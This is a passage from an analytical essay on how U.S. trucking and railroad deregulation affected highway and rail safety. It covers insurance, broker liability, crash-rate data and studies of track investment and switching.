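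If the insurer charges the same premium however the firm behaves, insurance makes safety worse. The firm no longer pays for ordinary crashes, so its average cost per crash falls to $5,800 and it would have 26 crashes a year. With $3 million of coverage, it would have no financial reason to prevent crashes. The effect would be smaller for real firms, which also face deductibles, damaged trucks and unhappy customers. Still, a higher minimum coverage requirement improves safety only to the extent that premiums reflect risk.

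Insurers, like regulators, have trouble judging small firms by their records. To decide how much weight to give a customer's own claims, actuaries use essentially the regression-to-the-mean formula above. If small trucking firms differ as much as in that example, a two-truck firm's record over two years should get a weight of only about one-sixth, and the rest of its premium would depend on the average for similar firms. An insurer can estimate the risk better by also looking at the drivers' records and the firm's inspections, but a new firm has few of those either.

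### The dispute over raising the minimum

In a 2010 dissertation at Northeastern University, the economist Robert Pritchard proposed raising the insurance minimum to $1.75 million. He argued that carriers bore only 41 percent of the cost of their crashes, citing an estimate that in 1994 they bore $6.09 million of the $14.8 million in crash costs per 100 million miles. He also argued that insurers overcharge safe carriers and undercharge unsafe ones because they cannot at first tell them apart.

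The OOIDA Foundation's *Analysis of Federal Motor Carrier Safety Policy* (2014) attacked the proposal on behalf of owner-operators, who would have to pay the higher premiums. It made several objections:

- Fatal truck crashes fell 16 percent between 2001 and 2011 without any increase in the minimum.
- Insurers already study the history of a carrier and its drivers.
- Car drivers are at fault in well over 65 percent of fatal crashes and injuries involving large trucks, so carriers should not have to pay the full cost.
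- Higher premiums could themselves push small carriers into financial distress, while many large carriers insure themselves.
- Insurers have limited capacity, and in the 1980s a shortage of liability coverage bankrupted many trucking companies.

The fall in fatal crashes is weak evidence about the effect of changing the insurance minimum, because the minimum never changed. Inflation eroded its real value throughout the decade, however, so the fall suggests that other influences on safety were stronger. The point about insurers holds better for large carriers than for small ones. The point about fault is a partly valid objection to the 41 percent figure, although a careful truck driver can avoid some crashes that a car driver would otherwise have caused.

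The objection about financial distress is the most interesting because the money-losing firms in GAO's study had more accidents. A profitable firm could easily absorb an extra $5,000 per truck, but the expense could put a weak firm out of business. Safety would improve if weak firms closed and safer ones took their freight, but it might not if the weak firms stayed open and spent less on tires to cover the expense. The OOIDA Foundation quotes an insurance industry official who said that most long-distance trucks already had coverage of at least $1 million, so an increase to $1.75 million would be a smaller change for them than the legal minimum suggests.

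### Suing the broker

Victims can sue a trucking company after a crash, and their lawyers can demand records that customers would never see. But a lawsuit comes too late to prevent that crash, and a small carrier may have nothing beyond its insurance to pay damages. Lawyers therefore look for a wealthier defendant, often the freight broker, which finds a carrier for the shipper and keeps the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier charges.

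Negligently choosing a contractor is grounds for a lawsuit in most states, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). For years, federal courts disagreed about whether such claims against brokers could go ahead. A 1994 law extended trucking deregulation to the states. It bars state laws related to carriers' or brokers' prices, routes and services, but preserves the states' power to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles".

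The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously settled the question on May 14, 2026, in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck struck his parked tractor-trailer in Illinois. He sued C.H. Robinson for hiring the truck's carrier, Caribe Transport, which had only a conditional safety rating. The Court held that the safety exception protects the claim because a duty to choose carriers with care concerns the trucks that will carry the goods.

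Justice Kavanaugh, in a concurring opinion, thought the case was closer. Congress had required insurance for carriers but not for brokers, which suggests that it did not expect people to sue brokers. He agreed with the Court because Congress had wanted economic deregulation, not safety deregulation, and because federal rules say almost nothing about how brokers should judge a carrier's safety, requiring only that the carrier be registered. He expected brokers who act reasonably to win their cases but acknowledged that litigation could still be costly for them.

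In July 2026 a Dallas jury awarded $604 million against C.H. Robinson, the carrier Lupus Superior and a driver over a 2021 pileup in Mississippi that killed the truck driver and three other people. A judge has since confirmed the verdict, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, and C.H. Robinson is appealing.

C.H. Robinson says that Lupus Superior had safely delivered nearly 270 loads for its customers and held a satisfactory rating, the highest available, before and after the crash. The plaintiffs showed that federal safety alerts had flagged the carrier for over a year, according to Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case*. Both can be true, because the rating comes from an audit and the alerts come from roadside data. The verdict is a poor guide to what counts as careful selection because, by C.H. Robinson's account, the jury also treated the driver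 as the broker's employee. That would make the broker responsible for his driving however carefully it had chosen the carrier.

### What brokers do with the risk

*A Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (LaPara and Griffin, 2026) reports that brokers have begun to use fewer carriers and that insurance premiums are rising sharply for some firms. C.H. Robinson cites research suggesting that up to 20 percent of carriers may lose work because nobody knows what standard they have to meet. The company has an interest in that argument, but the worry is reasonable. Brokers who want to protect themselves in court will prefer carriers with long records, which a two-truck firm can't produce even if it is careful. The shift could still make the roads somewhat safer, since larger firms have had lower crash rates on average. It would also restore some of the protection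 that established carriers lost in 1980.

A broker that refused every carrier above any federal threshold would have turned away 26 percent of the carriers with enough data in FMCSA's 2013 figures. Those carriers had a crash rate 66 percent higher than that of carriers below all the thresholds, so the test has some value, but most of them would not have had a serious crash on any particular load.

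The brokers' trade association, TIA, wants Congress to set one national standard that would let a broker hire any carrier that was registered with the FMCSA, had valid operating authority and carried the required insurance. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the Truck Safety Coalition opposed earlier versions, saying they would shield brokers from liability. The coalition has a good point, because a carrier with a conditional rating, like Caribe Transport, could meet all three requirements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Patrick and Barbara Kowalski Freight Brokers Safety Act* (2025) would instead penalize brokers that contract with unsafe carriers.

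Either approach would work better if the government's safety ratings of carriers were more reliable. In 2013, the FMCSA expected to propose new ratings that year, based on roadside performance as well as audits. A Senate bill still called for a new method in 2023. In May 2026, an amendment published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would have given the Secretary of Transportation a year to write one, considering all available data. The committee was then working on a highway bill, which it approved 62 to 2. The bill includes $5 billion over five years for the FMCSA's safety programs, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

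More data would let the agency rate many carriers it has never audited. It would help least with firms that have only one or two trucks, because even a complete record of their crashes and inspections may contain too few events to show whether they are safe.

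## The overall effect on highway accidents

Deregulation could have raised or lowered a trucking firm's number of accidents even if its brakes, drivers and schedules stayed as they were in 1979, because it changed which roads the firm's trucks used and how far they drove. More freedom to choose routes probably saved some lives, but cheaper trucking probably caused some deaths by putting more trucks on the road and drawing freight away from railroads.

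### Safer roads and more miles

Once the ICC dropped its detour rules, carriers moved mileage to the interstate highways, which have lower accident rates than any other roads. Moses and Savage regard this shift as a safety benefit of the reform. They would have expected more deaths from head-on collisions without it, since trucks on divided highways rarely meet cars head-on, but they do not estimate how many more.

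University of Michigan figures allow a rough estimate of the overall effect. Rural roads other than interstates carried 37 percent of truck travel but had 54 percent of the deaths, so truck travel on those roads was about twice as deadly per mile as elsewhere. Suppose that trucks drive 100 billion miles a year, that 5,000 people die in truck crashes, and that freer choice of routes moves 5 billion of those miles off those roads. Suppose also that lower freight prices then increase all truck travel by 10 percent.

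| | Miles on rural non-interstate roads | Miles on other roads | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 37.0 billion | 63.0 billion | 5,000 | 5.00 |
| After trucks change routes | 32.0 billion | 68.0 billion | 4,818 | 4.82 |
| After travel also grows by 10 percent | 35.2 billion | 74.8 billion | 5,300 | 4.82 |

The death rate falls by 3.6 percent, but 300 more people die. Any growth in travel above 3.8 percent would more than offset the lower death rate.

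The example probably understates the gain from each mile moved, because "other roads" includes city streets as well as interstates. Deregulation also saved some mileage by reducing detours and empty return trips.

### Freight that moved from rail to road

Moving freight by train kills fewer people than moving the same amount by truck, so a shift from rail to road can increase deaths even if neither industry becomes less careful. Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, reports an estimate by the economist Kenneth Boyer that deregulating both industries moved enough freight onto trucks to cause at least 30 extra deaths a year, and perhaps as many as 230. About 5,700 people died in truck crashes in 1985, so Boyer's range equals 0.5 to 4 percent of that total.

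Savage calls such effects huge compared with changes in safety within an industry. He has a good case for airlines, where he and a colleague estimated that cheap fares prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year because people flew instead of driving. His claim seems too strong for trucking, since the top of Boyer's range is below the rough upper limit of 6 percent from GAO's data for the effect of money-losing firms, and the bottom is very small.

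Truck accident rates would not show the deaths caused by extra truck traffic. If the extra trucks are as safe as the existing ones, deaths rise in proportion to truck-miles and the rate stays the same.

The same argument comes up in current debates about railroad rules. *The Railway Safety Act would shift freight*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes the bill, estimates that trucking causes 2.23 deaths per billion ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). In its most severe scenario, higher railroad costs push about 56 billion ton-miles onto the highways, which would mean about 125 more deaths in truck crashes, before subtracting the rail deaths avoided. The death rate it uses is an average that includes garbage trucks and local deliveries, but containers that leave the railroads would mostly travel long distances on interstates, where the rate is lower.

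### Traynor and McCarthy's model

Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, objected that earlier researchers had looked only at whether lower freight prices made firms spend less on safety. They added the end of route restrictions and the change in how many miles firms drove. In its simplest form, the argument is

accidents = M × a(s, q)

where M is truck mileage and a is the number of accidents per mile, which depends on safety spending s and on the mix of roads q. Deregulation could lower s, which raises a, and improve q, which lowers it, while M changes too. In the example above, the safer routes would offset a 3.8 percent increase in risk from lower safety spending. An analyst who considered only spending would predict more deaths per mile when there were none.

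Traynor and McCarthy estimated their model with accident data and concluded that deregulation had not made the highways less safe and might have made them safer. The data came from California, according to *The Effects of Safety Practices, Technology Adoption, and Firm Characteristics* (Dammen, 2005), which reviews this literature. Traynor and McCarthy returned to the question in *Economic-Regulation and Highway Safety in the Trucking Industry* (1993). Dammen summarizes the two papers as finding that highway safety did not depend on the economic environment and improved after 1980.

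A before-and-after comparison in one state includes the effects of everything else that changed there at the same time. In his doctoral thesis, *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety*, Traynor compared trucks with other vehicles and found that the law had made trucks relatively safer. This is a better comparison because cars and trucks share the same weather, road repairs and ambulances. But Congress also passed safety laws in the 1980s that applied only to trucks, and if those laws worked, trucks would have improved relative to cars with or without deregulation. Cars are also in most of the fatal truck crashes, so the two groups are not really separate.

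### Evidence from other states

California might have been unusual. In *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety*, Alexander pooled data from many states and compared accident, injury and death rates with and without deregulation, controlling for characteristics specific to each state. According to Dammen, Alexander found lower rates of death and injury with deregulation but no change in the overall accident rate.

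Alexander's result is weaker evidence that deregulation improved safety than it first appears. Seat belts, stronger cars and faster ambulances would produce the same pattern, because they make crashes less deadly without preventing them. More careful trucking should also have reduced the number of accidents.

The federal law also took effect everywhere at once, so there were no states without it to serve as a comparison. Holding constant the differences between Ohio and Texas does not remove a change that affected both in the same year. States did relax their own rules on trucking within their borders at different times during the 1980s and early 1990s, which offers a better test:

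effect = (change in reforming states) − (change in states that kept their rules)

If the accident rate fell 10 percent in states that deregulated local trucking and 12 percent in states that did not, deregulation would appear to have reduced the improvement by about 2 percentage points, although roads became safer in both groups. This comparison would measure only the effect of deregulating local trucking, and that effect would be harder to isolate because trucks from one group of states also drive in the other.

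Alexander also suggested why firms might spend more on safety after 1980. Drivers want higher pay for dangerous work, so a firm that cuts wages may have to offer better equipment or training instead. That is possible, but many drivers at the time reported the opposite.

Dammen identifies one analysis of accident trends that found harm. In 1988 Daicoff concluded that trucking kept getting safer after deregulation, but more slowly than before. Researchers led by Corsi found no significant increase in accident rates during the transition. Dammen cautiously concludes from the whole literature that deregulation had little or no effect on safety. She attributes the mixed results mainly to poor accident data and to the gradual pace of deregulation.

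### The national record

In a paper for the 1987 Northwestern conference, Schweitzer, a lawyer for the Private Truck Council of America, called the link between deregulation and poor safety a myth. Schweitzer reported that the rate of fatal truck accidents fell from 0.064 per million truck-miles in 1978 to 0.054 in 1983–85, a drop of about 15 percent.

Government data support his claim about the direction of the change. *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, lists yearly deaths and truck mileage. The rates below are deaths divided by mileage.

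| Year | Deaths in large truck crashes | Truck-miles (billions) | Deaths per 100 million truck-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4,483 | 81.3 | 5.51 |
| 1979 | 6,702 | 109.0 | 6.15 |
| 1980 | 5,971 | 108.5 | 5.50 |
| 1982 | 5,229 | 111.4 | 4.69 |
| 1985 | 5,734 | 123.5 | 4.64 |
| 1988 | 5,679 | 138.0 | 4.12 |
| 1992 | 4,462 | 153.4 | 2.91 |
| 2006 | 5,027 | 222.5 | 2.26 |
| 2007 (new mileage method) | 4,822 | 304.2 | 1.59 |
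| 2009 | 3,380 | 288.3 | 1.17 |
| 2022 | 5,969 | 331.3 | 1.80 |
| 2024 | 5,340 | 329.6 | 1.62 |

By this measure, the rate fell 22 percent between 1978 and 1983–85, more than Schweitzer reported. After 1982, drivers who felt that trucks were killing more people and economists who replied that trucks were getting safer were both right. Between 1983 and 1988, deaths rose 3 percent, from 5,491 to 5,679, but truck travel grew 19 percent, so the rate fell 13 percent.

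Less serious accidents also seemed to become rarer. Schweitzer presented an inflation-adjusted index of reported accidents per truck-mile that fell from 100 in 1978 to 69 in 1985. The index was adjusted because carriers had to report any accident with at least $2,000 in damage, so rising prices alone would have made more accidents reportable. This is weaker evidence than the record of deaths, because the carriers filed the reports themselves, and thousands of them were new and may not have known the rules.

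### Truck-miles or car-miles

Moses and Savage also report a larger drop. Between 1978 and 1985, deaths of car occupants in truck crashes fell 21 percent per mile driven by cars. They prefer this measure because it describes the risk to a motorist. But it can fall when people drive more, even if trucks become no safer. A rate per truck-mile is a better guide to whether trucking firms neglected safety.

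Deaths fall more per car-mile than per truck-mile when car travel grows faster than truck travel. According to FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025), travel by all vehicles grew 16 percent between 1980 and 1985, while truck travel grew 14 percent. Because these rates were so similar, it makes little difference which mileage is used. Deaths of car occupants in truck crashes fell 8 percent per truck-mile and 10 percent per mile driven by all vehicles. Most of the gap between 15 and 21 percent must come from something else, such as different end years or different ways of counting deaths and mileage.

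### The rise in deaths since 2009

The long decline ended in 2009. Deaths in truck crashes were 58 percent higher in 2024 than in 2009, while truck travel was 14 percent higher, so deaths per mile of truck travel rose by 38 percent. In the IIHS table, the death rate for people in cars and other passenger vehicles rose by 22 percent over the same period, although IIHS writes that death rates for vehicle occupants have varied little since 2009. Deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in truck crashes more than doubled, from 491 to 1,021.

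But the rate was unusually low in 2009, during a deep recession. The rate in 2024 was only 2 percent higher than in 2007. Truck safety seems to have stopped improving, and it was worse around 2021 and 2022.

Changes in the data also complicate comparisons. In 2007 the government adopted a new way of estimating mileage, and recorded truck-miles jumped 37 percent in one year. The FMCSA warns against drawing trends across this break, but Corsi drew one in 2012 when he reported that the fatal crash rate had fallen 77 percent, from 4.58 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.04 in 2009. If the new method explains the whole jump, the comparable fall was about 69 percent. In 2016 officials also began to count some heavy pickups as large trucks, which added 329 vehicles to that year's count of large trucks in fatal crashes. The national count also includes noncommercial vehicles, as FreightWaves' *Large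 truck crash fatalities fell 11% in 2023* notes, so not every death involves a trucking firm.

The new method did not change the figures for total travel by all vehicles, so they avoid the mileage problem. Crashes involving trucks killed 5,971 people in 1980 and 5,969 in 2022, while total travel more than doubled.

The rise in the rate after 2009 is poor evidence against the 1980 law because it began three decades later. A delayed effect is conceivable, but anyone proposing one would have to explain why the rate fell for most of the first thirty years.

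### What else changed in the 1980s

The timing of the early improvement fits the recession better than deregulation. The death rate fell 24 percent between 1979 and 1982 and then barely moved until 1985, although new firms kept entering and prices kept falling. Deaths also fell sharply in the later recession, by 30 percent between 2007 and 2009, while truck travel fell only 5 percent. Recessions seem to remove some of the most dangerous driving. Schweitzer's comparison, from 1978 to 1983–85, includes all of the early fall.

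Drunk driving declined too. IIHS estimates that 17 percent of the truck drivers who died in crashes in 1982 had a blood-alcohol level of at least 0.08 percent, compared with 9 percent in 1988. Deaths of truck drivers per truck-mile fell 18 percent over those six years, and the drop in deaths of drunk drivers accounted for about half of that decline. Among drivers of cars and other passenger vehicles who died, the share at or above 0.08 percent fell from 51 to 42 percent. Less drunk driving in passenger vehicles would also have made collisions with trucks less common.

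Seat belts are a less convincing explanation for the fall in truck-related deaths. If they were the main reason, deaths should have fallen least among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts don't protect.

| Deaths in truck crashes per 100 million truck-miles | 1980 | 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars and other passenger vehicles | 3.44 | 2.91 | −15 percent |
| People in large trucks | 1.16 | 0.66 | −43 percent |
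| Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | 0.83 | 0.48 | −42 percent |

Car occupants benefited least. Seat belts surely saved some of them, but growing car traffic meant more chances for a truck to hit a car. The large fall in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists is consistent with trucks having moved to interstates, where few people walk or cycle. It could also mean that fewer people were walking, cycling or riding motorcycles near trucks.

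Roads overall also became safer. Savage (1999), in *The Economics of Commercial Transportation Safety*, compared tractor-trailers and similar trucks with all other vehicles from 1977 to 1996. Fatal crash rates fell for both groups, and from the mid-1980s they appeared to fall faster for trucks. This advantage disappears over a longer period. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Yearly snapshot* (2026) reports that deaths per mile in all motor vehicle crashes fell 64 percent between 1975 and 2024. Deaths in truck crashes per truck-mile fell 71 percent using recorded mileage, but only about 60 percent after correcting for a jump in that mileage in 2007.

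The safety laws of 1982, 1984 and 1986 could explain why trucks improved faster than cars from the mid-1980s. Moses and Savage mention federal funding for an almost tenfold increase in roadside inspections. The laws came too late to explain the fall between 1979 and 1982, but the rate dropped another 37 percent between 1985 and 1992, as they were taking effect. *What a Difference a Quarter Century Makes* (Freund 2019), a review by a federal safety official, also describes the surge in new carriers and the growth of safety rules over the same period.

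Savage argues that the government had to replace a safety check that entry controls had provided. On this view, the national accident record reflects both deregulation and tighter safety enforcement, so it cannot be used to estimate what would have happened if Congress had only removed the economic controls.

### The 1987 conference and Elvik's meta-analysis

The participants at Northwestern generally agreed that deregulation had not raised the death rate. According to Moses and Savage, they had found "no objective evidence" that it had made the highways less safe. Several papers linked competition to unsafe practices, but those links explained only a small part of all accidents. Participants strongly favored addressing any problems through safety measures rather than a return to economic regulation.

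Moses and Savage do not claim that everyone at the conference agreed with their summary. The conference took place only seven years after the law, and its data mostly ended in 1985. Its conclusion was reasonable, but a lack of evidence for harm does not show that there was none, particularly when the expected harm was small.

According to OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), a 2006 review by the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik covered 25 studies from four countries, 18 of them about the United States. Eleven dealt with road transport, ten with aviation, two with railways and two with traffic that shifted between kinds of transport. Elvik used meta-analysis, which averages the estimates from many studies and normally gives more weight to the more precise ones.

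He found no statistically significant change in road safety and no apparent effect on air travel. Railways had become safer, but he had only two studies, neither an experiment, and he warned that deregulation was not necessarily the cause.

Averaging many estimates reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a mistake the studies share. According to Elvik, most of the studies assumed that accident rates would have continued their long-term trend without deregulation. He thought this was perhaps the most reasonable assumption, provided researchers had described the trend well.

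It is hard to estimate what the death rate for American trucks would have been without deregulation. The rate rose by about 2.8 percent a year between 1975 and 1979. Had that trend continued, it would have reached 7.2 deaths per 100 million truck-miles in 1985. The actual rate was 4.6, so deregulation would seem to have cut the death rate by 36 percent, which is not credible. Daicoff, who thought that safety had been improving before 1980, used the same kind of reasoning and reached the opposite conclusion. The official series of deaths per truck-mile only starts in 1975, so the result depends heavily on which earlier data a researcher uses and how far back they go.

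### How weak firms can crash more while the national rate falls

The earlier formula for new firms also works for financially weak ones. If w is now their share of truck miles, k is their accident rate relative to that of healthy firms, and r is the healthy firms' rate, then

national rate = r × [1 + w(k − 1)]

Competition can increase the share of miles driven by money-losing firms, but better roads, fewer drunk drivers and tougher enforcement reduce the accident rate for everyone. In GAO's sample, money-losing firms had about 1.36 times the accident rate of other firms. If deregulation doubled their share of miles from 10 to 20 percent, which is a pessimistic assumption, and the other firms' rate stayed the same, the national rate would rise from 1.036 to 1.072 times that rate, an increase of 3.5 percent.

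The death rate fell 16 percent between 1980 and 1985. If deaths follow the same pattern as the accidents GAO studied, the rate would have fallen by about 18 percent without the extra weak firms. The country's trucks became safer overall even though the weak firms were more dangerous than the healthy ones.

New firms would add to the effect, but many of them were also unprofitable, so adding the two effects together would count some trucks twice. Safer routes would work in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, they reduced the death rate by 3.6 percent, enough to hide the whole effect of the weak firms. The effect of the weak firms should also shrink as the weakest close and stronger firms take over their freight.

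The finding that unprofitable firms crash more does not establish that deregulation made trucking less safe. The falling national rate also does not prove that the critics were wrong about how firms behave under pressure. A 3.5 percent increase in the 1985 death rate would have meant about 190 more deaths that year, too few to distinguish from the rate's normal yearly variation.

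## How railroads became safer after the Staggers Act

A railroad owns and repairs its own track, while a truck runs on a road that the government maintains. A railroad short of money can save a lot by leaving worn ties and rails in place, and many did so in the 1960s and 1970s. According to GAO, the Class I railroads (the largest freight railroads by revenue) had put off more than $4 billion of maintenance and investment by 1976. About a third of them were losing money at the time.

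### Worn track before 1980

Skipping track repairs saves money immediately, but the track becomes dangerous only slowly. Suppose a mile of track has 3,000 wooden ties that each last 30 years, so the railroad has to replace 100 a year. If it replaces only 50, fewer than 2 percent of the ties are overdue after one year, but about 17 percent are overdue after ten. *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (Savage 1998) calls this kind of saving insidious because shippers take some time to notice its effects.

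Railroads were also introducing heavier freight cars, which put more strain on weak track. Derailments from broken rails rose sharply, and in 1969 a series of tank cars ruptured, with disastrous results for people who lived beside the tracks. Congress passed the Federal Railroad Safety Act the next year. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the government's rail safety agency, then divided track into six classes, each with its own speed limit.

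A railroad could keep using bad track under a slow order, which tells crews to reduce speed over it. Slow trains do less damage when they derail, but they also tie up crews and locomotives for longer and make service worse. This was a problem for railroads that were already losing customers to trucks.

Accidents caused by track defects rose by two-thirds per mile of track between 1975 and 1978. All collisions and derailments per train-mile peaked in 1979 according to Savage's book, but in 1978 according to his 2003 paper.

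It is hard to say how much the accident rate had risen before 1975 because, as in trucking, inflation made more accidents reportable. For years, the government did not adjust the damage threshold for rising prices. But inflation can't explain the rise in deaths. In the early 1970s, the rate of railroad employee deaths per hour worked was 30 percent higher than in 1960. Barnekov writes in *Railroad Deregulation* that by the end of the decade there was serious talk of nationalizing the railroads.

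### Golbe's study of railroad profits and accidents

Golbe's 1983 study, which Savage summarizes, compared the finances of 90 larger railroads between 1963 and 1967 with their collisions and derailments per gross ton-mile (one ton of train and freight moved one mile). Railroads that lost money had accident rates two-thirds higher than those of profitable ones. In a similar study that GAO later did of trucking firms, the gap was 36 percent. Among the unprofitable railroads, those with large losses had more accidents than those with small losses.

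The ICC still controlled railroad prices in the 1960s, so deregulation cannot explain Golbe's result. The result suggests that financially weak carriers can be dangerous even when the government protects them from price competition.

Part of the gap may come from the kind of work the weak railroads did. Many of them were in the East and Midwest. A railroad with short hauls and a lot of yard work will have more accidents and higher costs per ton-mile than one that hauls grain a thousand miles, even if its track is just as good. Accidents may also have added to some of the railroads' losses. But Savage reports plenty of other evidence that financially troubled railroads put off track repairs in these years, so a shortage of money probably caused at least some of the accidents.

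A theoretical objection is that the owners of a failing railroad should want to maintain its track to the end, because another company usually buys the track and will pay less if it is in bad condition. Savage replies that this incentive did not seem to restrain the managers and shareholders of several railroads in the 1960s.

### More money for track

Although the Staggers Act let railroads raise many of their rates, rates fell by an average of about 22 percent after inflation between 1980 and 1987, according to an ICC estimate that GAO cites. Railroads still earned more money for repairs because their costs fell even faster than their revenue.

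GAO calculates that railroad revenue fell by about 4.3 percent a year after inflation between 1981 and 1988, while operating expenses fell by 4.8 percent. At those rates, a railroad that began with $100 million in revenue and $95 million in expenses would have $73.5 million in revenue and $67.3 million in expenses after seven years. Its profit would have grown from $5 million to $6.2 million.

Railroads cut nearly half their workforce between 1980 and 1988, and they closed or sold unprofitable lines. Winston (2005), in *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, reports that their track shrank from 270,000 miles to 170,000 by the early 2000s. Traffic per mile of track rose from 3.4 million to 8.9 million ton-miles. A railroad that carries more than twice as much freight per mile of track has more revenue to maintain each mile. The lines that railroads closed or sold may also have included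 their worst track.

GAO puts railroads' average return on investment at 4.9 percent in the 1980s, up from 2.5 percent in the 1970s. The FRA's *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* shows a rise from about 2 percent in the 1970s to about 7 percent in the early 2000s. Although the industry was recovering in the 1980s, most large railroads still earned less than investors required, and the five largest accounted for most of the gains.

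Spending on track and structures grew from just under $1 billion in 1980 to roughly $3.5 billion in 1985. Some of this increase came from a change in accounting. Until 1983, railroads counted the replacement of worn track as an operating expense, and afterward they counted it as investment. GAO warns that the figures before and after the change are not completely comparable.

Spending declined after 1985, though it stayed above the average for the 1970s. Railroads may have spent less because they had caught up on overdue repairs, not because they had begun to neglect their track again. In the example above, a railroad clearing its backlog of 500 ties in five years would have to replace 200 ties a year, four times as many as before. Once it had caught up, it would need to replace only 100 a year.

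The FRA reports $364 billion in spending on track and equipment between 1980 and 2002, or about $16 billion a year. The total includes routine maintenance as well as new investment.

Evidence about the track itself avoids these accounting problems. In 1988 the Department of Defense, which monitors the lines it would need in a war, told Congress that the rail network was in its best condition in two decades. An FRA survey of small railroads found that most of their track did not need substantial repair, even though many of these railroads had taken over lines that larger companies wanted to abandon.

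Accidents from track defects fell sharply between 1982 and 1987, according to GAO, and remained well below their earlier level despite a rise in 1988. Accidents with other causes must have fallen too, because track defects still accounted for nearly a third of train accidents in 1988, compared with about 39 percent in 1982. If track accidents had halved and all others had stayed the same, their share would have dropped to about 24 percent.

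Railroads spent less on equipment during the 1980s, yet Savage shows that by 1996 the rate of accidents caused by defective cars and locomotives was a third of what it had been in 1981. The spending figures are somewhat misleading because shippers and leasing companies owned about a quarter of the freight cars in 1980 and nearly half in 1996. Even so, the railroads' own investment cannot explain every improvement in safety.

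### Dennis's test of track investment

Dennis (2002), in *Changes in Railroad Track Accident Rates*, tested whether the railroads that invested more had fewer track accidents. He treated safety as something a railroad produces from several inputs, much as a factory produces goods from labor and machines. In a simple form, such a model is

log(track accident rate) = a + b × log(track investment) + c × log(federal inspections) + error

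If b is −0.5, a railroad that invests 10 percent more has about 5 percent fewer track accidents, provided inspections stay the same.

Using data from 1983 to 1994, Dennis found that track investment had a statistically significant effect on accidents. Federal regulation did not, whether he measured it by inspections, defects found or violations. After accounting for the inputs, he also found no significant differences between companies in how fast their accident rates changed.

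This directly supports the link between spending and safety, but the data begin after the steepest rise in accidents had already reversed, so they cannot show what caused the turnaround. A railroad may also have invested in its track because federal rules required it to, in which case the effect of the rules would appear in the model as an effect of investment. Dennis was also a senior economist at the railroads' trade association, which had an interest in the result. That is no reason to dismiss his findings, but it would help if someone else repeated the test.

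The timing also suggests that the Staggers Act does not fully explain the decline in accidents. Accidents began to fall in 1978 or 1979, before the law passed, and Savage dates the large rise in track investment to 1982. More money for track probably helped to sustain the decline, but something else must have started it.

### Less switching

Switching means sorting cars in yards and sidings to make up or break up trains. A boxcar might travel from a factory to a nearby yard, join a train with other customers' cars, and go through one or more other yards before reaching its destination. At each yard, workers uncouple it, push it onto another track and couple it to a new train. A unit train needs almost no switching. It carries a single commodity, such as coal, from a mine to a power plant and returns empty without anyone sorting the cars.

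The Staggers Act encouraged this change by letting railroads sign contracts that offered a lower price for a full trainload. Mergers also helped because a car that used to pass from one railroad to another could now stay with one company. The Mercatus Center, a research group that favors deregulation, argues that before 1980 it was largely infeasible for railroads to use unit trains widely or consolidate routes.

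Savage reports that switching fell from about 30 percent of train-miles in the mid-1970s to 13 percent in the mid-1990s. About 70 percent of collisions and 60 percent of derailments happen in yards and sidings, so less switching should mean fewer accidents.

A simple formula gives an idea of how many fewer. Let s be the share of train-miles spent on switching, y the number of accidents per mile of switching, and m the number per mile of other running. Then

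accident rate = s × y + (1 − s) × m

Derailments greatly outnumber collisions, and about 60 percent of the two combined happened in yards and sidings in 1996. Switching made up only 13 percent of train miles that year, so its accident rate per mile was 4.6 times the overall rate, while the rate for other running was 0.46 times the overall rate. A mile of switching was therefore about ten times as likely to produce an accident as a mile of other running. If switching had made up 30 percent of miles, with the same two rates, the overall accident rate would have been 71 percent higher.

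The answer depends on the years in which yards and sidings accounted for 60 percent of accidents. The table compares the 1996 calculation with one that assumes the same share for the mid-1970s.

| 60 percent of accidents in yards and sidings in | Danger of a switching mile relative to other miles | Rate with 30 percent switching | Rate with 13 percent switching | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 10 times | 1.71 | 1.00 | 41 percent |
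| Mid-1970s | 3.5 times | 1.00 | 0.76 | 24 percent |

The 1996 version is better supported because Savage's shares closely match that year's accident reports. More recent data also support it. In *Mandated Reciprocal Switching May Cause More Railroad Worker Accidents and Casualties*, McLaughlin (2022) calculates that switching produced 3.7 times as many accidents per hour as ordinary running in 2019, and 3.4 times as many in 2020. The difference per mile is larger because trains go faster on the main line than in a yard. If they go three times as fast, switching produces 10 to 11 times as many accidents per mile.

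The actual rate of collisions and derailments fell by about 75 percent, from an indexed 100 at the peak to about 25. Less switching alone would have reduced it only to about 59, even in the calculation that attributes the most to switching. The further drop of 57 percent, from 59 to 25, means that accidents must have become much rarer in yards, on main lines or in both. This agrees with Savage's observation that accidents fell faster than switching did.

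Switching also can't explain why accidents rose before 1979. Its share of train-miles was steady or slightly falling in the mid-1970s, when accidents caused by bad track were increasing quickly.

The decline in switching began before the Staggers Act passed, so the law does not explain all of it. Winston describes a long-run shift in railroad traffic toward bulk goods, which suit unit trains, and some of that shift would probably have happened without the law.

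### New small railroads

The Staggers Act also made it easier for large railroads to sell branch lines to new companies. GAO counts about 200 new railroads formed this way in the 1980s. New trucking firms appeared to have more accidents in their first years, so one might have expected the same of these railroads. Savage compared railroads of different sizes from 1994 to 1996.

| Accidents per million train-miles | Large railroads | Medium railroads | Small railroads |
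|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Derailments | 2.4 | 3.7 | 8.8 |

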